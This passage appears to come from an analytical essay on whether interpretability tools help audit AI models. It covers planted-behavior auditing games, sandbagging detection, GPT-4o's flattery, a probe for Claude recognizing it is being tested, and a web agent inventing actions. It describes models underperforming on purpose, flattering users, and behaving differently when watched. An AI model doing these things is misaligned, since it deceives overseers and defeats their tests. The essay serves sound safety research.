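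User studies of XAI had shown much the same thing about people, who often failed to turn accurate information into better decisions. A static test, which checks whether an SAE's items relate to the planted behavior, would have given the SAE credit in the programming case. Only the full audit showed that those items did not help the investigator.

Tests on planted behaviors may even overstate how well internal tools work. Earlier research found that training a model on a narrow topic leaves easily read traces in its activations, and that an agent using those traces could infer the topic much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. A flaw that emerges gradually from a model's main training might not leave such a clear trace.

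Some evidence, however, leaves room for internal tools. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which Sheshadri and colleagues cite, investigators tried to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests. Access to the models' text alone was not enough, though this doesn't show that internal tools would have succeeded.

### Flaws that nobody planted

GPT-4o's extreme flattery was a serious flaw that nobody had planted, and people noticed it from the model's behavior. According to Potts, OpenAI fixed it by improving the later stages of training and the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. He wrote that he would have been convinced of interpretability's value for safety if it had played a meaningful part, but as far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals contributed.

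That fits the results of AuditBench, where the agent reliably found planted flattery just by chatting. But flattery is easy to find with behavioral testing because it shows in ordinary answers, so one such case is little evidence about flaws that rarely show. Potts himself expects behavioral tests to start failing as stakes rise and situations become more adversarial. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* also says that behavioral methods are weak against a model that deceives its developers, but that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to fill the gap.

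Developers have nevertheless begun to use internal evidence when they assess their own models. Astral Codex Ten describes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's testing. Anthropic gave the model tempting opportunities to cheat, and it behaved suspiciously well. This could mean that it was honest or that it had recognized it was being tested. So Anthropic built a linear probe for the concept of being in a test and ran it during the experiments. The probe indicated that the model recognized it was being tested between 8% and 17% of the time. Anthropic also suppressed the concept to see how the model would behave without it.

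This is a sensible use of internal access, because we can't tell from a model's good behavior in tests whether it would also behave well when nobody is testing it. The method is a linear probe, which is about as simple as an internal method can be. Linear probes were also the baseline that SAEs failed to beat at detecting harmful requests.

The figure of 8–17% needs some care because nobody planted this awareness, so there is no known answer to check the probe against. The probe's accuracy also depends on the examples used to build it. A natural baseline is to count how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. If these mentions and the probe nearly always agree, the probe adds little. If the probe often responds when the model has written nothing about a test, either it has detected something that the text doesn't show or it is wrong. A suppression experiment could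 help decide which, but it needs a control, such as suppressing a random direction by the same amount, because any disturbance to a model's activations might change its behavior.

### A web agent that invents buttons

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, 2026) applied most of the field's standard tools to one natural flaw. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. For instance, when asked to find a used Tesla on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

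The results varied a great deal from one tool to the next:

- A linear probe could predict an invented action before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80 (where 0.5 is guessing).
- Steering along a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones.
- Adjusting the attention heads and layers that seemed responsible corrected at most 8.9%.
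- The SAE items that best separated invented from valid actions had no clear connection with the problem.

If the steering results held for all the actions, the share of invented ones would fall from about 33% to about 10%, a large practical gain from a simple internal method. But when Aghzal and colleagues presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in the JSON data format, the probe became much less accurate and the steering much less effective. The direction they had found partly reflected the format of the list, so a developer who redesigned the prompt would have to start again.

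The team also made some progress on why the model invents actions. The logit lens suggested that the model settles on a generic action, such as "Search" or "Find", whether or not the page offers it. (A few layers before the end, the action often appeared as the Chinese word for "search", then changed to the English one.) Activation patching confirmed that the list of actions influences the choice, but did not identify which property of the list causes the error. The standard methods work best when two inputs differ in one respect, such as a single name, but two steps on real websites differ in almost everything. The team tried removing the model's chosen action from the list, but this led to an invented action only 38% of the time, and the two runs soon had nothing in common.

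For someone who only wants a reliable web agent, it would be much simpler to write a few lines of code that compare each action with the list. This would catch every invented action, because the study counts an action as invented if it isn't on the list. The program could then ask the model to choose again. The new action might not be useful, and steering may well work better, but the main experiments don't compare the two methods.
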